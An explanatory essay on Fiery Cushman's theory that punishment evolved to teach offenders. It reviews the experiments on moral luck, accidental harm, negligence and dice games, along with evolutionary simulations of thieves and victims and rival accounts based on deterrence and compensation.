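# Fiery Cushman's theory of punishment as a teaching signal

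## The claim that punishment evolved to teach

Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard University, argues that punishment evolved because it teaches. Someone who suffers for harming another person learns to treat that person better, and the punisher benefits from the change. This claim is the core of Cushman's 2015 article *Punishment in Humans*, published in *Philosophy Compass*, and it grew out of experiments that he and his co-authors began publishing in 2008. He offers it as an explanation for why people punish accidents, and why punishers mostly feel that an offender deserves to suffer and give little thought to what the suffering will achieve.

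### The leaf pile

A story that Cushman and the psychologist Justin Martin put to people online illustrates the first puzzle. Cynthia is driving home with her two brothers when the younger one asks her to drive through a large pile of leaves at the roadside, and she does. Two children are hiding in the leaves, and the car kills them both. *They Should Have Known Better* (Nobes and Martin, 2021) recounts that 94% of participants wanted Cynthia punished, with an average sentence of one to three years in prison. When the pile instead contained some large sticks and no children, 85% wanted no punishment. Nautilus' *How the Tension Between Mercy and Blame Shaped Our Legal Codes* (2017) reports that the 94% wanted her imprisoned. It traces the story to a real accident and quotes Cushman's comment that the difference is "a matter of pure luck".

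Philosophers call it moral luck when we judge two people differently because chance gave the same conduct different results. This is a problem because it breaks the Control Principle, which looks hard to deny. In the version from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 15*, two people should not get different moral assessments if they differ only in things beyond their control, such as, in Cynthia's case, what was in the leaves.

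Legal penalties also break the rule. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) opens with Hal and Peter, who drink together at a bar, drive home drunk and both skid on the snow. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a young girl. In Massachusetts at the time, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter between two and a half and fifteen years in prison. Cushman points out that equal penalties don't feel right either, since few people would let Peter off with a $250 fine or imprison Hal for years for hitting a tree.

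### Two senses in which punishment is "for" something

Retribution and deterrence are the two classic reasons for punishing. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, whether or not it does any good. On the deterrence view, a penalty is worth imposing if it leads the offender, or anyone who hears of it, to offend less. In *To Punish or to Leave*, Martin and Cushman (2015) accept from earlier research that ordinary people's motives for punishing are largely retributive. At first, this seems to rule out the idea that punishment is for teaching.

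Biologists distinguish a trait's ultimate function, the benefit for which natural selection favoured it, from its proximate mechanism, the feeling or mental process that produces the behaviour in the moment. People eat ripe fruit because it tastes sweet, without needing to think about calories, but the taste for sweetness spread because sugar fed the ancestors who had it. Cushman's claim concerns the ultimate function of punishment. An angry victim can want an offender to suffer simply because he deserves it, with no thought of teaching him anything. That anger may still exist because the punishment it motivated taught offenders over many generations.

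A person can respond to a cheating partner by trying to teach him or by deciding whether to keep him. The first response, partner control, means changing how the partner behaves by punishing or rewarding him. The second, partner choice, means staying with him or leaving for someone better. Martin and Cushman cite experiments in which people who punished a cheating partner later trusted him as much as they trusted a partner who had cooperated all along, while people who let the offence pass tended to avoid him. That makes sense if punishing is an attempt to change a partner's behaviour and declining to punish often means giving up on him. In a dice game of their own, Martin and Cushman also found that accidental outcomes mattered when people punished a partner but hardly at all when they chose whether to leave him.

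Partner control only works on a partner who can learn. The simplest relevant kind of learning is reinforcement learning, in which a learner comes to choose, by trial and error, the actions that bring the most reward over time. Rewarded actions become more likely and painful ones less likely. *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality* (2015), another Cushman review from the same year, describes how habits form in roughly this way, as rewards "stamp in" a link between a situation and a response. In planning, which is slower and more flexible, a person imagines what various actions would lead to and picks one. Punishment could plausibly work either by weakening a habit or by giving a planner one more consequence to foresee.

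### What the 2008 experiments measured

This line of research began with evidence on a narrower question than evolution. Cushman wanted to know whether "how wrong was it?" and "how much punishment does she deserve?" are the same question. He wrote eight stories, each with eight versions that varied whether the agent believed the act would cause harm, whether she wanted it to, and whether harm occurred. In one story, Jenny is in a sculpture class, welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either thinks or doesn't think that the heat will travel down the metal and burn his hand, she either wants or doesn't want to burn him, and he either gets burned or happens to let go in time.

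Volunteers on a website called the Moral Sense Test each read eight scenarios and answered on a seven-point scale. Each of four groups of 160 answered only one kind of question: how wrong the behaviour was, how permissible it was, how much blame the agent deserved, or how much punishment she should get. Cushman then calculated how much of the variation between versions of a story came from each of the three factors.

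| Judgment | Belief | Desire | Harm that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

These are shares of the variation in average ratings, so they don't reflect how much individuals disagree. Even so, the gap between 3% and 20% is large. Outcome-sensitivity, the tendency to punish according to the harm that occurred even when nobody intended it, barely affects judgments of wrongness.

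Belief and desire together still account for more than three times as much of the variation in punishment as the outcome does, and people gave only slight blame for purely accidental harm. The largest gap between wrongness and blame was in the opposite case, where Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails. Her failure reduced blame much more than it reduced wrongness.

Cushman explains the pattern with two mental processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and examine the state of mind behind it. Judgments of wrongness depend almost entirely on the second process, while punishment and blame depend on both, and the two can conflict. He connects this with the developmental psychology of Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, who found that young children judge mostly by consequences and older children more by intentions. Piaget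 and Kohlberg thought the later way of judging replaced the earlier one, but Cushman thinks the earlier one survives in adults and still influences punishment. He told Nautilus that the "you caused it, you should suffer" response "never goes away".

The better test of the two-process model is its odd prediction that people will punish a failed murder attempt less if the victim then dies of something unrelated. The death should prompt them to look for its cause, and that search should lead them away from the would-be murderer. In Cushman's story, a runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing him allergic to them. In one version the rival is fine. In the other he dies because the salad happens to contain hazelnuts, to which he is allergic. With 200 people reading each version, 19.5% gave the runner no prison time when the rival lived and 34.5% when he died. In a second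 sample of 100 per version, the figures were 16% and 45%. Cushman calls this "blame blocking". Among people who gave any sentence, its length did not differ reliably between the versions, which suggests that the second process is blocked either entirely or not at all. He cautions that this last point rests on a null result from a single pair of stories.

The 2008 result has held up very well for wrongness but less well for blame. On wrongness, Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, still cites it as the evidence that people give priority to what the agent believed and wanted. On blame, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, point out that Cushman's participants weren't told whether Jenny took any precautions. When participants learned that her partner got burned, they may have concluded that she was careless and should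 have asked the teacher or made him wear gloves. They would then be judging her carelessness, which is a legitimate thing to judge, and luck would have little to do with it.

Nobes and Martin had already tested this with the leaf-pile story and 343 new participants. The story alone gave almost the original result. Of 42 people who read about sticks, 36 wanted no punishment, and of 40 who read about the children, 30 wanted at least a year in jail. Other participants also read that Cynthia had been careful, negligent or reckless. Their blame depended on how negligent they thought she had been, and the children's deaths had no detectable effect on it beyond that. But the deaths raised punishment by 5.35 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Of this increase, 4.54 points were a direct effect and only 0.64 came from the impression that Cynthia had been negligent.

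Negligence still strongly affected punishment. When the children died and Cynthia had been negligent or reckless, 71 of 89 people wanted her jailed for at least a few weeks. When the children died but she had not been negligent, 14 of 41 did. When she was negligent or reckless but hit only sticks, 4 of 84 did. So people usually punish heavily only when the driver was careless and the result was bad. The challenge did little to weaken the 2008 finding that outcomes directly affect punishment, which is the part the teaching theory most depends on.

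### From a partner who learns to a sense of desert

All of this describes proximate mechanisms. It leaves open why anyone should have a mind that punishes by results. In *Punishment in Humans*, Cushman starts from the fact that people have a strong sense of who should suffer punishment, when and how. Many features of that sense, he proposes, are consistent with a simple adaptive model in which punishment evolved to teach social partners how to behave in future interactions. Spelled out, the model is a chain of four steps:

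1. A social partner can learn from what happens to him.
2. Punishing him for a harmful act therefore changes what he does next.
3. The punisher, who will deal with him again, gains more from the change than the punishment cost.
4. Selection therefore favours people whose intuitions about desert lead them to punish where punishment teaches.

Learning was part of the idea from early on. The word appears in the titles of a paper, *The Coevolution of Punishment and Prosociality Among Learning Agents*, and a 2013 book chapter by Cushman, *The Role of Learning in Punishment, Prosociality, and Human Uniqueness*.

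The chain explains why people punish accidents, because a well-meaning partner can still harm you. If he keeps dropping things on your foot, you are better off once he takes more care, whatever his intentions were. Martin and Cushman call an accident a "teachable moment" for this reason, and Cushman had already told the Harvard Gazette in 2009 that punishing accidents might be adaptive because it teaches others when to "watch out".

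The chain also fits the 2008 experiments, in which outcomes affected judgments of punishment more than judgments of wrongness. The teaching theory explains this difference, because punishment is what changes the other person. If moral luck were a general bias, in which a vivid bad outcome influenced whatever people thought next, it should affect wrongness as much as punishment. In the 2015 review of intentional action, Cushman also suggests that judgments of character serve partner choice, by helping people decide whom to trust, and more tentatively that judgments of wrongness help people control their own conduct. The later finding about blame leaves punishment as the only judgment that outcomes affect directly, which suits the theory. But scolding also teaches, so a defender of the theory has to explain why blame isn't more like punishment in this respect.

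The theory is testable because each link in the chain can fail. The first fails if the person who caused the harm could not have acted otherwise. He then has nothing to learn, so people should care less about the outcome. Justin Martin's Harvard dissertation, *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* (2018), makes this prediction and reports support for it.

The third link looks weaker. It requires that punishers benefit overall from punishing partners they will meet again, even though those partners can retaliate. In a pilot for the dice game in which the same pairs were to play a second round, Martin and Cushman saw almost no punishment or reward. Participants explained afterwards that they feared retaliation. One pilot among students at a table is weak evidence about human evolution, but the fear is reasonable, and it arises in the very relationships where teaching should benefit punishers most.

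The second link assumes that learners respond to a penalty as something unpleasant to avoid. But in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) find that people interpret it as a message.

In the fourth link, Martin and Cushman propose that evolution shaped retributive impulses "to some degree" towards teaching, so the impulses can misfire where there is no lesson to give. They do not claim that people punish in order to teach, or that every punishment teaches something. This is sensible for any evolved disposition, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender may explain away a pointless punishment as a misfire. Martin and Cushman limit this defence by predicting that the errors will appear in punishment but not in responses that have no teaching function, such as leaving a partner.

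### Courts, churches, firms and classrooms

Most of the punishment that first comes to mind today does not take place between two partners. A judge who sentences a burglar will probably never deal with him again and gains nothing personally if he reforms. In the second half of his 2015 thesis, Cushman writes that punishment as people practise it today goes beyond any biologically evolved mechanism and also depends on cultural institutions, meaning the criminal justice system and its many smaller counterparts in churches, corporations, clubs and classrooms.

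He describes these institutions as "a kind of 'exaptation'", the biological term for a trait that arose for one use and later came to serve another. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew. In Cushman's account, the original trait is the intuition about when someone deserves punishment, which benefited the individual who punished. Culturally evolved norms then use that intuition to produce cooperative benefits for a whole group. Presumably the norms are easier to maintain because people already feel that offenders deserve punishment, but history and anthropology are better suited than laboratory experiments to show how far an institution can depart from that feeling before people stop supporting it.

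A penal code is therefore poor direct evidence about evolution. An ancient intuition may partly explain the gap between Hal's fine and Peter's prison term, but legislators wrote that gap into law and can change it. Cushman told Nautilus that legal codes tend to be based only on outcomes at first and to acquire "a greater and greater focus on intent" as they develop; the magazine's example of an early code is Hammurabi's "eye for an eye". He does not treat the evolutionary explanation as a defence of punishing accidents. In the Harvard Gazette interview in which he suggested that the practice might be adaptive, he also said that policymakers would do well to ask whether it would be fairer to focus on intent.

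## Why people punish accidents

On the teaching theory, people punish accidents because a penalty can make even a well-meaning partner more careful. It could correct at least two kinds of accidental harm. Sometimes a person doesn't know that he is hurting anyone, like a neighbour who practises the drums while you sleep after a night shift. At other times, he knows the risk but takes too little care. Neither person intends harm, so neither would be penalised if people punished only intentional harm. When the penalty depends on the harm caused, he can avoid another one only by working out what he did and doing something else.

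Punishment for carelessness is harder to explain, because a careless person often hasn't decided anything. Someone who leaves a pan on a lit stove may never have thought about the pan, so it isn't obvious what a penalty could discourage. In *One thought too few*, Sarin and Cushman (2024) accept that people sometimes punish negligence because of the harm, because it suggests a bad character, or because the person earlier chose not to take care. But they think people also punish the lapse itself in some cases that these explanations don't cover.

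Sarin and Cushman's explanation of why punishing forgetfulness would be useful, first circulated as a preprint (Sarin and Cushman, 2022), depends on how thoughts come to mind. Actions tend to come to mind when they have high value, possible results when they would be very good or very bad, and other knowledge when it helps with the task at hand. Rewards and punishments change these values. After someone is scolded for leaving the stove on, checking it becomes a more valuable thought on the way out of the kitchen, and therefore a more likely one. So punishment could reduce forgetting even though nobody chooses to forget. They draw on existing research about memory and decision-making. A direct test would be whether people who are scolded for forgetting something later forget it less.

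There is some evidence that people do punish the lapse. In three earlier studies, reported in *Why do we punish negligent behaviors?*, Sarin and Cushman found that participants punished negligent people whether or not any harm followed, and punished negligent people who did no harm more than careful people who did. In the leaf-pile story, however, people were more likely to want jail for a driver who killed the children without being negligent than for a negligent or reckless driver who hit only sticks. The severity of the harm probably explains much of the difference, since few people would jail a driver for hitting sticks, however badly she drove. The kind of lapse seems to matter too. *Varieties of Negligence* (2026) proposes that people's reactions depend on what caused the failure of thought, including whether the person lacked diligence.

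### Three dice and a trembling hand

People reading a story about an accident can imagine carelessness that the story doesn't mention. Cushman, Anna Dreber and colleagues avoided this problem in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (2009) by using dice. One player chose one of three dice and rolled it to determine how to divide some money with a second player. The selfish die had a two-thirds chance of giving everything to the player who rolled it, the fair die had the same chance of an even split, and the generous die had the same chance of giving everything to the second player. Each die also had a one-sixth chance of producing each of the other two results. The second player knew which die the first had chosen and could then add to or subtract from the first player's money.

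Responders gave much more weight to the result of the roll than to the choice of die, although the choice was in plain view.

People may take money from a lucky partner because they dislike unequal shares, whatever they think of his conduct. Another condition tested this by giving the first player no control over the split. Responders still took money after stingy results, so a wish for equal shares explains part of the effect. But they took more when the first player had chosen a die, and the player's intent did not explain the increase.

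### Punishing a partner and leaving one

The teaching theory predicts that accidents should matter less when people decide whether to keep a partner than when they decide whether to punish one. A bad roll is weak evidence of how the partner will behave next time, and someone who leaves won't benefit from anything the partner learns. Martin and Cushman tested this in 2015 with 117 students at Brown University. A player called the Roller divided $4 using one of two dice. The selfish die had a two-thirds chance of giving the Roller all $4 and a one-third chance of an even split, and the fair die had these odds reversed. In one condition, the Responder could raise or lower the Roller's payoff by up to $2 at no cost. In the other, the Responder could keep the same Roller for another round or switch to a new one.

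Each Responder answered for all four combinations of die and result before learning which had occurred. Of the 31 who could punish or reward, 14 took the choice of die into account and 14 took the result into account, with some doing both. The choice and the result affected the size of punishments and rewards equally. Of the 31 who could leave, 24 took the choice into account and only 8 took the result into account.

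The comparison between the two conditions is less clear because 12 of the potential punishers gave the same answer in all four cases, while only three people in the other condition did. Nine of the 12 always gave the Roller the full $2, and one explained, "It didn't affect me, so why not be generous". The percentages below are the shares of people who took each factor into account.

| People included | Result, when punishing | Result, when leaving | Choice, when punishing | Choice, when leaving |
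|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responders whose answers varied (47) | 73.7% | 28.6% | 73.7% | 85.7% |
| All Responders (62) | 45.2% | 25.8% | 45.2% | 77.4% |
| All Responders, plus Rollers' hypothetical answers (116) | 47.5% | 28.1% | 39.0% | 78.9% |

The difference in attention to results is statistically significant in the top row but not in the middle one (p = 0.18). It is significant again when the sample includes the Rollers, who also said what they would have done as Responders. The direction is the same in every row. This evidence is suggestive but would be weak on its own.

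Liddell and Kruschke (2014), in *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions*, had already found the same contrast with a different game and far more people. Players paid points into a common pool, and a random error of two to four points raised or lowered each payment. Everyone could see both the intended and the actual payment. In an experiment with 351 students, fines depended more on the actual payment, while decisions to exclude someone from the game depended more on the intended one. These fines cost the punisher a quarter of a point for every point deducted, whereas punishment in the two-dice game was free.

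Liddell and Kruschke's game also deals with a weakness in the 2015 design. Taking money from a partner can even out the earnings from the round just played, but leaving him can't, so a wish for equal shares would also make results matter more for punishing than for leaving. Liddell and Kruschke controlled for how much more the other player had earned than the punisher, and the actual payment still predicted fines.

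In a follow-up, Martin and co-authors (2022) found that intent began to influence how children chose partners at an earlier age than it influenced how they punished.

### Accidents with and without a choice

The theory also predicts that people will punish an accident less when the person could not have acted differently. Martin and Cushman (2016), in *Why we forgive what can't be controlled*, tested this with four stories. In one, a doctor can treat a patient's hearing problem with Option A, which has a 66% chance of success, or Option B, which has a 33% chance. If the treatment fails, the doctor gets to publish a prestigious paper, so he has a selfish reason to choose B. In both versions of the story the doctor used A and it failed, but some participants read that he chose A, while others read that he had to use it because the patient turned out to be allergic to the medicine for B.

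The doctor who had a choice showed better intentions, since he turned down the option that would probably have helped his career. But participants assigned him more punishment, an average of 2.93 on a nine-point scale, compared with 2.43 for the doctor who had no choice. The effect is small (d = 0.22, or about a fifth of a standard deviation), but it also appeared in three more experiments, with effect sizes between 0.17 and 0.26. Participants also thought the doctor with a choice had done more to cause the bad result.

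People wanted to punish the doctor who chose A more than the one who had to use it, even though they thought the first doctor had better character. He scored 3.23 on a scale where lower numbers meant better character, and the doctor who had to use A scored 3.99.

This is hard to reconcile with psychologists' two usual explanations for moral luck. The outcome-bias explanation is that a bad result upsets people and the feeling biases their judgment. The hindsight-bias explanation is that people who learn of a bad result decide that whoever caused it must have been careless or ill-intentioned. Either bias should lower ratings of character when it raises punishment. When Martin and Cushman used a scale that allowed for good intentions as well as bad ones, participants also rated the doctor with a choice as more clearly wanting the patient to recover.

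But their own pilot study suggests that biases still play some part. Among 95 people who read the stories with both good and bad endings, the ending accounted for 26% of the variation in punishment and 11% of the variation in character ratings. The theory requires a larger effect on punishment, but if character judgments only served to predict future conduct, the ending should hardly have affected them.

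The philosopher Neil Levy defends something like hindsight bias in *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* (2016). He suggests that a bad outcome makes the agent seem to have cared less about others, but that this impression affects only blame. Judgments of wrongness come from a separate process that uses explicit information about beliefs and desires. This fits the finding that outcomes affect blame more than wrongness, and Levy points to evidence that the mechanism behind blame develops earlier in childhood. The impression would be hard to detect by asking people what they think the agent wanted, so the 2016 ratings can't settle whether he is right. The leaf-pile result is more of a problem for his account, because the deaths there raised punishment directly and hardly raised blame at all.

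### Feeling for the victim

Empathy could also make people punish accidents. In *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, Patil, Calò and colleagues (2017), including Cushman, found in four studies that people who felt more empathy judged accidental harm more harshly. The correlations with people's general tendency to empathise were weak, between 0.13 and 0.18. In another study, Patil and colleagues told some participants to share the victim's pain. These participants punished the person who caused the accident more than other participants did, but did not judge the act more wrong. The difference between the two effects narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

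Patil and colleagues then scanned people's brains while they judged stories. Regions that respond to other people's pain were more active when participants decided how much to blame someone for an accident than when they decided how acceptable the act was. The participants' ratings did not show the same difference, though, which weakens the evidence from the scans.

Empathy is something a punisher feels, so it can be part of the proximate mechanism and still be compatible with the teaching theory. It would be a rival theory if it fully explained why punishment depends on outcomes, but it probably doesn't. In the dice games, the punisher is the person who lost money, so there is no other victim to empathize with.

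### A player with nothing to learn

The strongest reason to doubt the teaching explanation comes from the experiments used to test it. A Roller who chooses the fair die and gets a selfish result has already made the best choice available. He has nothing to learn, and a fine might even push him towards the selfish die.

A hypothetical example with the 2015 dice shows how much less a fine deters the selfish choice when it depends on the result of the roll instead of the choice of die. Suppose every selfish result brings a fine of *f* dollars. Someone who rolls the selfish die pays it two-thirds of the time, and someone who rolls the fair die pays it one-third of the time, so the fine makes the selfish die worse by an average of *f*/3 relative to the fair one. A fine for choosing the selfish die, whatever the result, makes it worse by the full *f*.

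Now suppose the punisher can't see the die clearly and identifies it correctly with probability *q*. Someone who chose the selfish die then pays the fine with probability *q*, and someone who chose the fair die pays it with probability 1 − *q*.

| What the punisher fines | Average fine with the selfish die | Average fine with the fair die | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A selfish result | 2*f*/3 | *f*/3 | *f*/3 |
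| The selfish choice, seen clearly | *f* | 0 | *f* |
| The selfish choice, read correctly with probability *q* | *qf* | (1 − *q*)*f* | (2*q* − 1)*f* |

Fining results teaches better than fining the apparent choice only when 1/3 is greater than 2*q* − 1, so *q* must be below 2/3. The threshold is 2/3 because, with these dice, the result correctly indicates the choice two-thirds of the time. A punisher who can judge choices more accurately than that should ignore the roll. If she can only guess, *q* is 1/2 and fining the apparent choice teaches nothing.

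In the experiments *q* was 1, because the Responder knew which die the Roller had picked. In everyday life, it is often hard to tell how much attention a driver was paying, and a person who meant harm has reason to call it an accident. When the harm is clear but the person's state of mind is hard to judge, punishing people for results could have taught them better on average.

Martin and Cushman reply that the impulse to punish bad results was useful over evolutionary time, and that people overextend it to a game where it doesn't help. The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because cases where punishment doesn't help can be explained as overextensions of a useful impulse.

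People apply the rule far too broadly. In one of the 2016 experiments, the doctor's only alternative was a placebo that could not have cured the patient. Participants still punished him more when he had turned down the placebo than when the hospital had run out of it (2.43 versus 2.13). This suggests that people respond to whether someone had a choice, without considering whether another choice would have been better.

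In one version of Liddell and Kruschke's game, each player's actual payment equalled the intended one half the time and was completely random otherwise, so players could do nothing to prevent a difference between the two. Fines still depended on the actual payment just as much as they did in a version where players had some control. The teaching theory predicts that they would depend on it less, as punishment did in the doctor stories.

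The two-dice game also can't show that the fines would have worked. The selfish die earned a Roller $3.33 on average and the fair one $2.67, so a maximum fine of $2 on every selfish result would only just have cancelled the 67-cent advantage. The fines in the game took effect only one time in twelve, which reduced their average influence on the choice to less than six cents. Martin and Cushman kept this influence low so that Rollers would show their real preferences, and 23 of the 28 Rollers who faced possible fines chose the selfish die.

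### The learning experiments

Cushman planned to test whether penalties for accidents teach. The National Science Foundation gave Brown University $84,987 for the project, which ran from September 2012 to August 2014, according to the grants database Grantome. He proposed using games such as dice and darts, in which accidents are common, to find out whether people learn best when penalties depend on the outcome or on their intent. Darts are a good choice because players can improve their aim, while nobody can get better at rolling a fair die. He also planned to test whether people learn more from punishment for harmful acts than for harmful failures to act.

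The project report covers the work on punishment, partner choice and uncontrollable accidents. It contains no results from the learning games, and no later paper reporting them has turned up.

Martin's dissertation, *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck*, reports a further test, but it also concerns people who punish. A victim benefits from teaching an offender to behave better, so she should need no outside pressure to punish, while an onlooker benefits less and may need some. Martin found that people punish onlookers who leave an offence unpunished, but not victims who do so.

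## Why punishers seek retribution instead of calculating its effects

People often want to punish even when nobody can learn from it, which is surprising if punishment evolved to teach. *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2016) uses a game in which one player divides $10 between himself and a second player, and a third can spend her own money to reduce what he keeps. The players are anonymous and play only once, so the third player gains nothing from any lesson she teaches, yet people in many societies pay to punish stingy dividers.

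The simplest answer is that a fixed rule saves thought. A victim who follows a rule such as "hit back when someone robs you" doesn't have to predict how a penalty will affect someone else's behaviour, perhaps for years ahead. A law review article by Walker Wilson compares moral outrage to other mental shortcuts that once served people well. But this can't be the whole answer, because people sometimes want a penalty even when it takes no effort to see that it is pointless.

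Cushman argued in 2013 that punishment could not evolve as a way to encourage cooperation if punishers gave up whenever their partners failed to improve (recounted in Liddell and Kruschke, *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions*). Partners could then end the punishment by refusing to learn, and stubborn offenders would do better than teachable ones. Punishers should therefore ignore how likely their punishment is to work. Cushman had already supported this argument with evolutionary simulations in 2009.

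### The thief and the victim

Cushman later studied the problem with Adam Morris, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman, using a game in which a thief can steal or refrain and a victim can retaliate or let it go. In *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment* (2017), they argue that learning from experience is useful to both players because opponents differ, but that either player can also learn the wrong thing.

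In an invented example, a theft moves $2 from the victim to the thief, and the victim can then pay $1 to make the thief lose $5. In a single round, retaliating only adds to the victim's losses. Over many rounds it can reduce them, because a thief who loses $3 on every theft has a reason to stop. If he needs ten punished thefts to learn this, the victim loses $30 and then nothing more. A victim who never retaliates loses $2 a round, so her losses exceed $30 after 15 rounds. If the thief will never stop, however, retaliating raises the victim's losses from $2 a round to $3.

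The table gives the long-run results per round, with the thief's payoff first.

| | Victim learns | Victim always retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| Thief learns | $2, −$2 if the victim gives up first; $0, $0 if the thief does | $0, $0 |
| Thief always steals | $2, −$2 | −$3, −$3 |

When both players learn, the outcome depends on who gives up first. The victim is at a disadvantage because retaliating leaves her worse off immediately, while the benefit comes later, as thefts that don't happen. She punishes the thief right after he steals, but he can also see whether she keeps retaliating.

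If the victim tends to give up first, a thief loses nothing by learning from punishment. He earns $2 from a victim who learns to stop retaliating, just as a stubborn thief would, and avoids losing $3 a round to one who always retaliates. Once most thieves learn, a victim does better by always retaliating, since she loses nothing instead of $2. Selection therefore tends to produce thieves who learn from punishment and victims who always retaliate.

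If the thief tends to give up first, the same reasoning leads to the opposite result. A flexible victim does as well as a rigid one against flexible thieves and loses less to stubborn ones, so victims become flexible, and stubborn thieves then do better than flexible ones. Punishment therefore need not become rigid in every game. Morris and colleagues likewise conclude that the outcome depends on "the game's learning dynamics".

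The simulations gave the players a realistic way of learning. *Flexible theft and resolute punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman, 2014), an earlier version of the project, used Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. An agent estimates how much reward each action brings in each situation, and after every attempt it moves the estimate towards the reward it got. The agents reproduced according to the objective payoffs they earned, but they learned from a subjective reward, which could include inherited likes and dislikes. Natural selection acted on these likes and dislikes.

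With the invented payoffs above, an agent that inherits a liking for retaliation worth more than $1 will find retaliation rewarding even if the thief never stops, no matter how much experience it has with him. An agent with a dislike of theft worth less than $2 can still learn to rob a victim who doesn't fight back. MacGlashan and colleagues found that agents typically evolved a bias towards punishing thieves that was too strong to unlearn, and a bias against stealing that was weak enough for them to exploit anyone who didn't punish.

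The inherited liking for retaliation is the model's closest equivalent to a retributive motive. The agent punishes because punishing is rewarding in itself, but the liking spread because thieves learned from being punished. This illustrates the distinction between ultimate function and proximate mechanism much more concretely than the comparison with ripe fruit. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar but more general result, that learners who pursue only their own success are evolutionarily unstable in most classical two-player repeated games.

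MacGlashan and colleagues also ran a behavioural experiment with people and found qualitatively similar results: "Flexible theft, but resolute punishment." Morris and colleagues included one too. I'd expect angry people to punish rigidly whatever the origin of their anger, so the experiments support the prediction that punishers are rigid more than they support the explanation of why.

The argument for rigidity also depends on punishment working. *Punishment*, a review of the functions of punishment, reports mixed evidence that it does. In laboratory games, defectors sometimes respond to light penalties but not harsh ones, or in early rounds but not later ones. The review also notes signs that journals favour studies in which punishment increases cooperation, and it points out that most studies with an overall positive result don't let players retaliate. If offenders retaliate, a victim who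 always punishes could do worse than one who gives in.

Larger groups also change the result. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* reports a simulation with groups of five, in which the chance that an agent would punish a free rider rose from 10% to only about 20% in a representative run. That was enough, and no agent had to be resolute, because with four potential punishers there was a 59% chance that at least one would act.

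### When fines stop working

People do notice whether punishment works. Liddell and Kruschke let people fine or exclude other players in their group, and found that they tended to exclude players who did not contribute more after a fine, instead of fining them again. Liddell and Kruschke conclude that punishment is flexible, contrary to theories that predict a fixed response.

This counts against the strong claim that punishers ignore effects. It is weaker evidence against the thief-and-victim model, where the victim can't leave. A stubborn thief can wear down a victim only if she has to keep dealing with him. If she can exclude him, she can stop wasting money on fines without rewarding his stubbornness. A harder test would remove the option of exclusion and see whether people keep fining a player who never improves. In addition, the other players in these games were computer programs, although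 the instructions said only that they might be.

The retributive motive may be more sensitive to punishment's effects than the word "retribution" suggests. Neuroscience News' *Children More Willing to Punish if the Wrongdoer Is ‘Taught a Lesson’* reports a Yale study in which children as young as four gave something up to punish wrongdoers, and did so more readily when they believed it would teach a lesson. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* finds that adults accept a milder penalty for an unfair partner if the partner will also read the reason for it. Someone who only wanted the partner to suffer would have no reason to make that trade. So the motive's rigidity is probably a matter of degree: people care whether an offender gets the point, but they don't need to expect any improvement before they punish.

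### Protecting oneself

Krasnow and colleagues think punishment evolved to deter people from mistreating the punisher. In a small ancestral community, someone who cheated your neighbour might well cheat you next. If they are right, anonymous games set off a response that made sense among people who met repeatedly.

They tested this by asking punishers to guess how the divider would choose between, say, $10 for himself and $20 for someone else. Each punisher guessed how he would treat the other player and how he would treat the punisher, and earned 25 cents for each correct guess. Punishers inferred that a person who was stingy to someone else would be stingy to them too, and those inferences predicted how much they punished. In a second experiment, some punishers also learned how the divider had treated them personally, and they then punished according to that treatment. If punishment existed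 to uphold a group's rules, punishers should have weighed an offence against a stranger as heavily as one against themselves.

Deterrence and teaching overlap considerably, since in both cases the punisher benefits when an offender behaves better. But they differ on how to treat accidents. A stingy result from a fair die doesn't indicate that the player cares too little about others, so a mechanism for deterring disregard should ignore it. Yet people punished such results in the 2009 and 2015 dice games. Teaching explains this better than deterrence does, although deterrence better explains why onlookers punish.

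Krasnow and colleagues add that a person who lets an offence pass may look afraid and so invite others to exploit her, which gives punishers another reason to be rigid. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* presents a model in which people who always retaliate gain a reputation that deters others, provided that others can find out about it, even if the offender learns nothing. If reputation is the main reason for rigidity, people should become more flexible when nobody else can learn what they did, whereas rigidity in the thief-and-victim model doesn't depend on an audience.

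### Repairing the damage

Punishment could also serve to restore fairness between offender and victim. Baumard (2012), in *The Restorative Logic of Punishment*, argued that people punish for this reason, and not to support cooperation in the group. In a newer version of this idea, the offender compensates for the loss and also gives up something extra, to deter him from doing it again.

*Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* (2026) tested Cushman's theory in four experiments with 74 Mentawai horticulturalists in Indonesia and 600 adults in the United States. Participants wanted victims compensated in the same currency as their loss. They also wanted harsher punishment when the victim had suffered more, even if the offender had gained no more. They endorsed penalties beyond restitution, with higher ones for repeat offenders and intentional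 offences.

Compensation is a serious rival explanation for why people punish accidents. If you break my pot by accident, you owe me a pot even if you have nothing to learn. Compensation also explains why victims should get back the kind of thing they lost, which wouldn't matter if the purpose were to teach. The finding about suffering does less to favor compensation over teaching, because a teacher also has more reason to prevent a serious mistake than a minor one.

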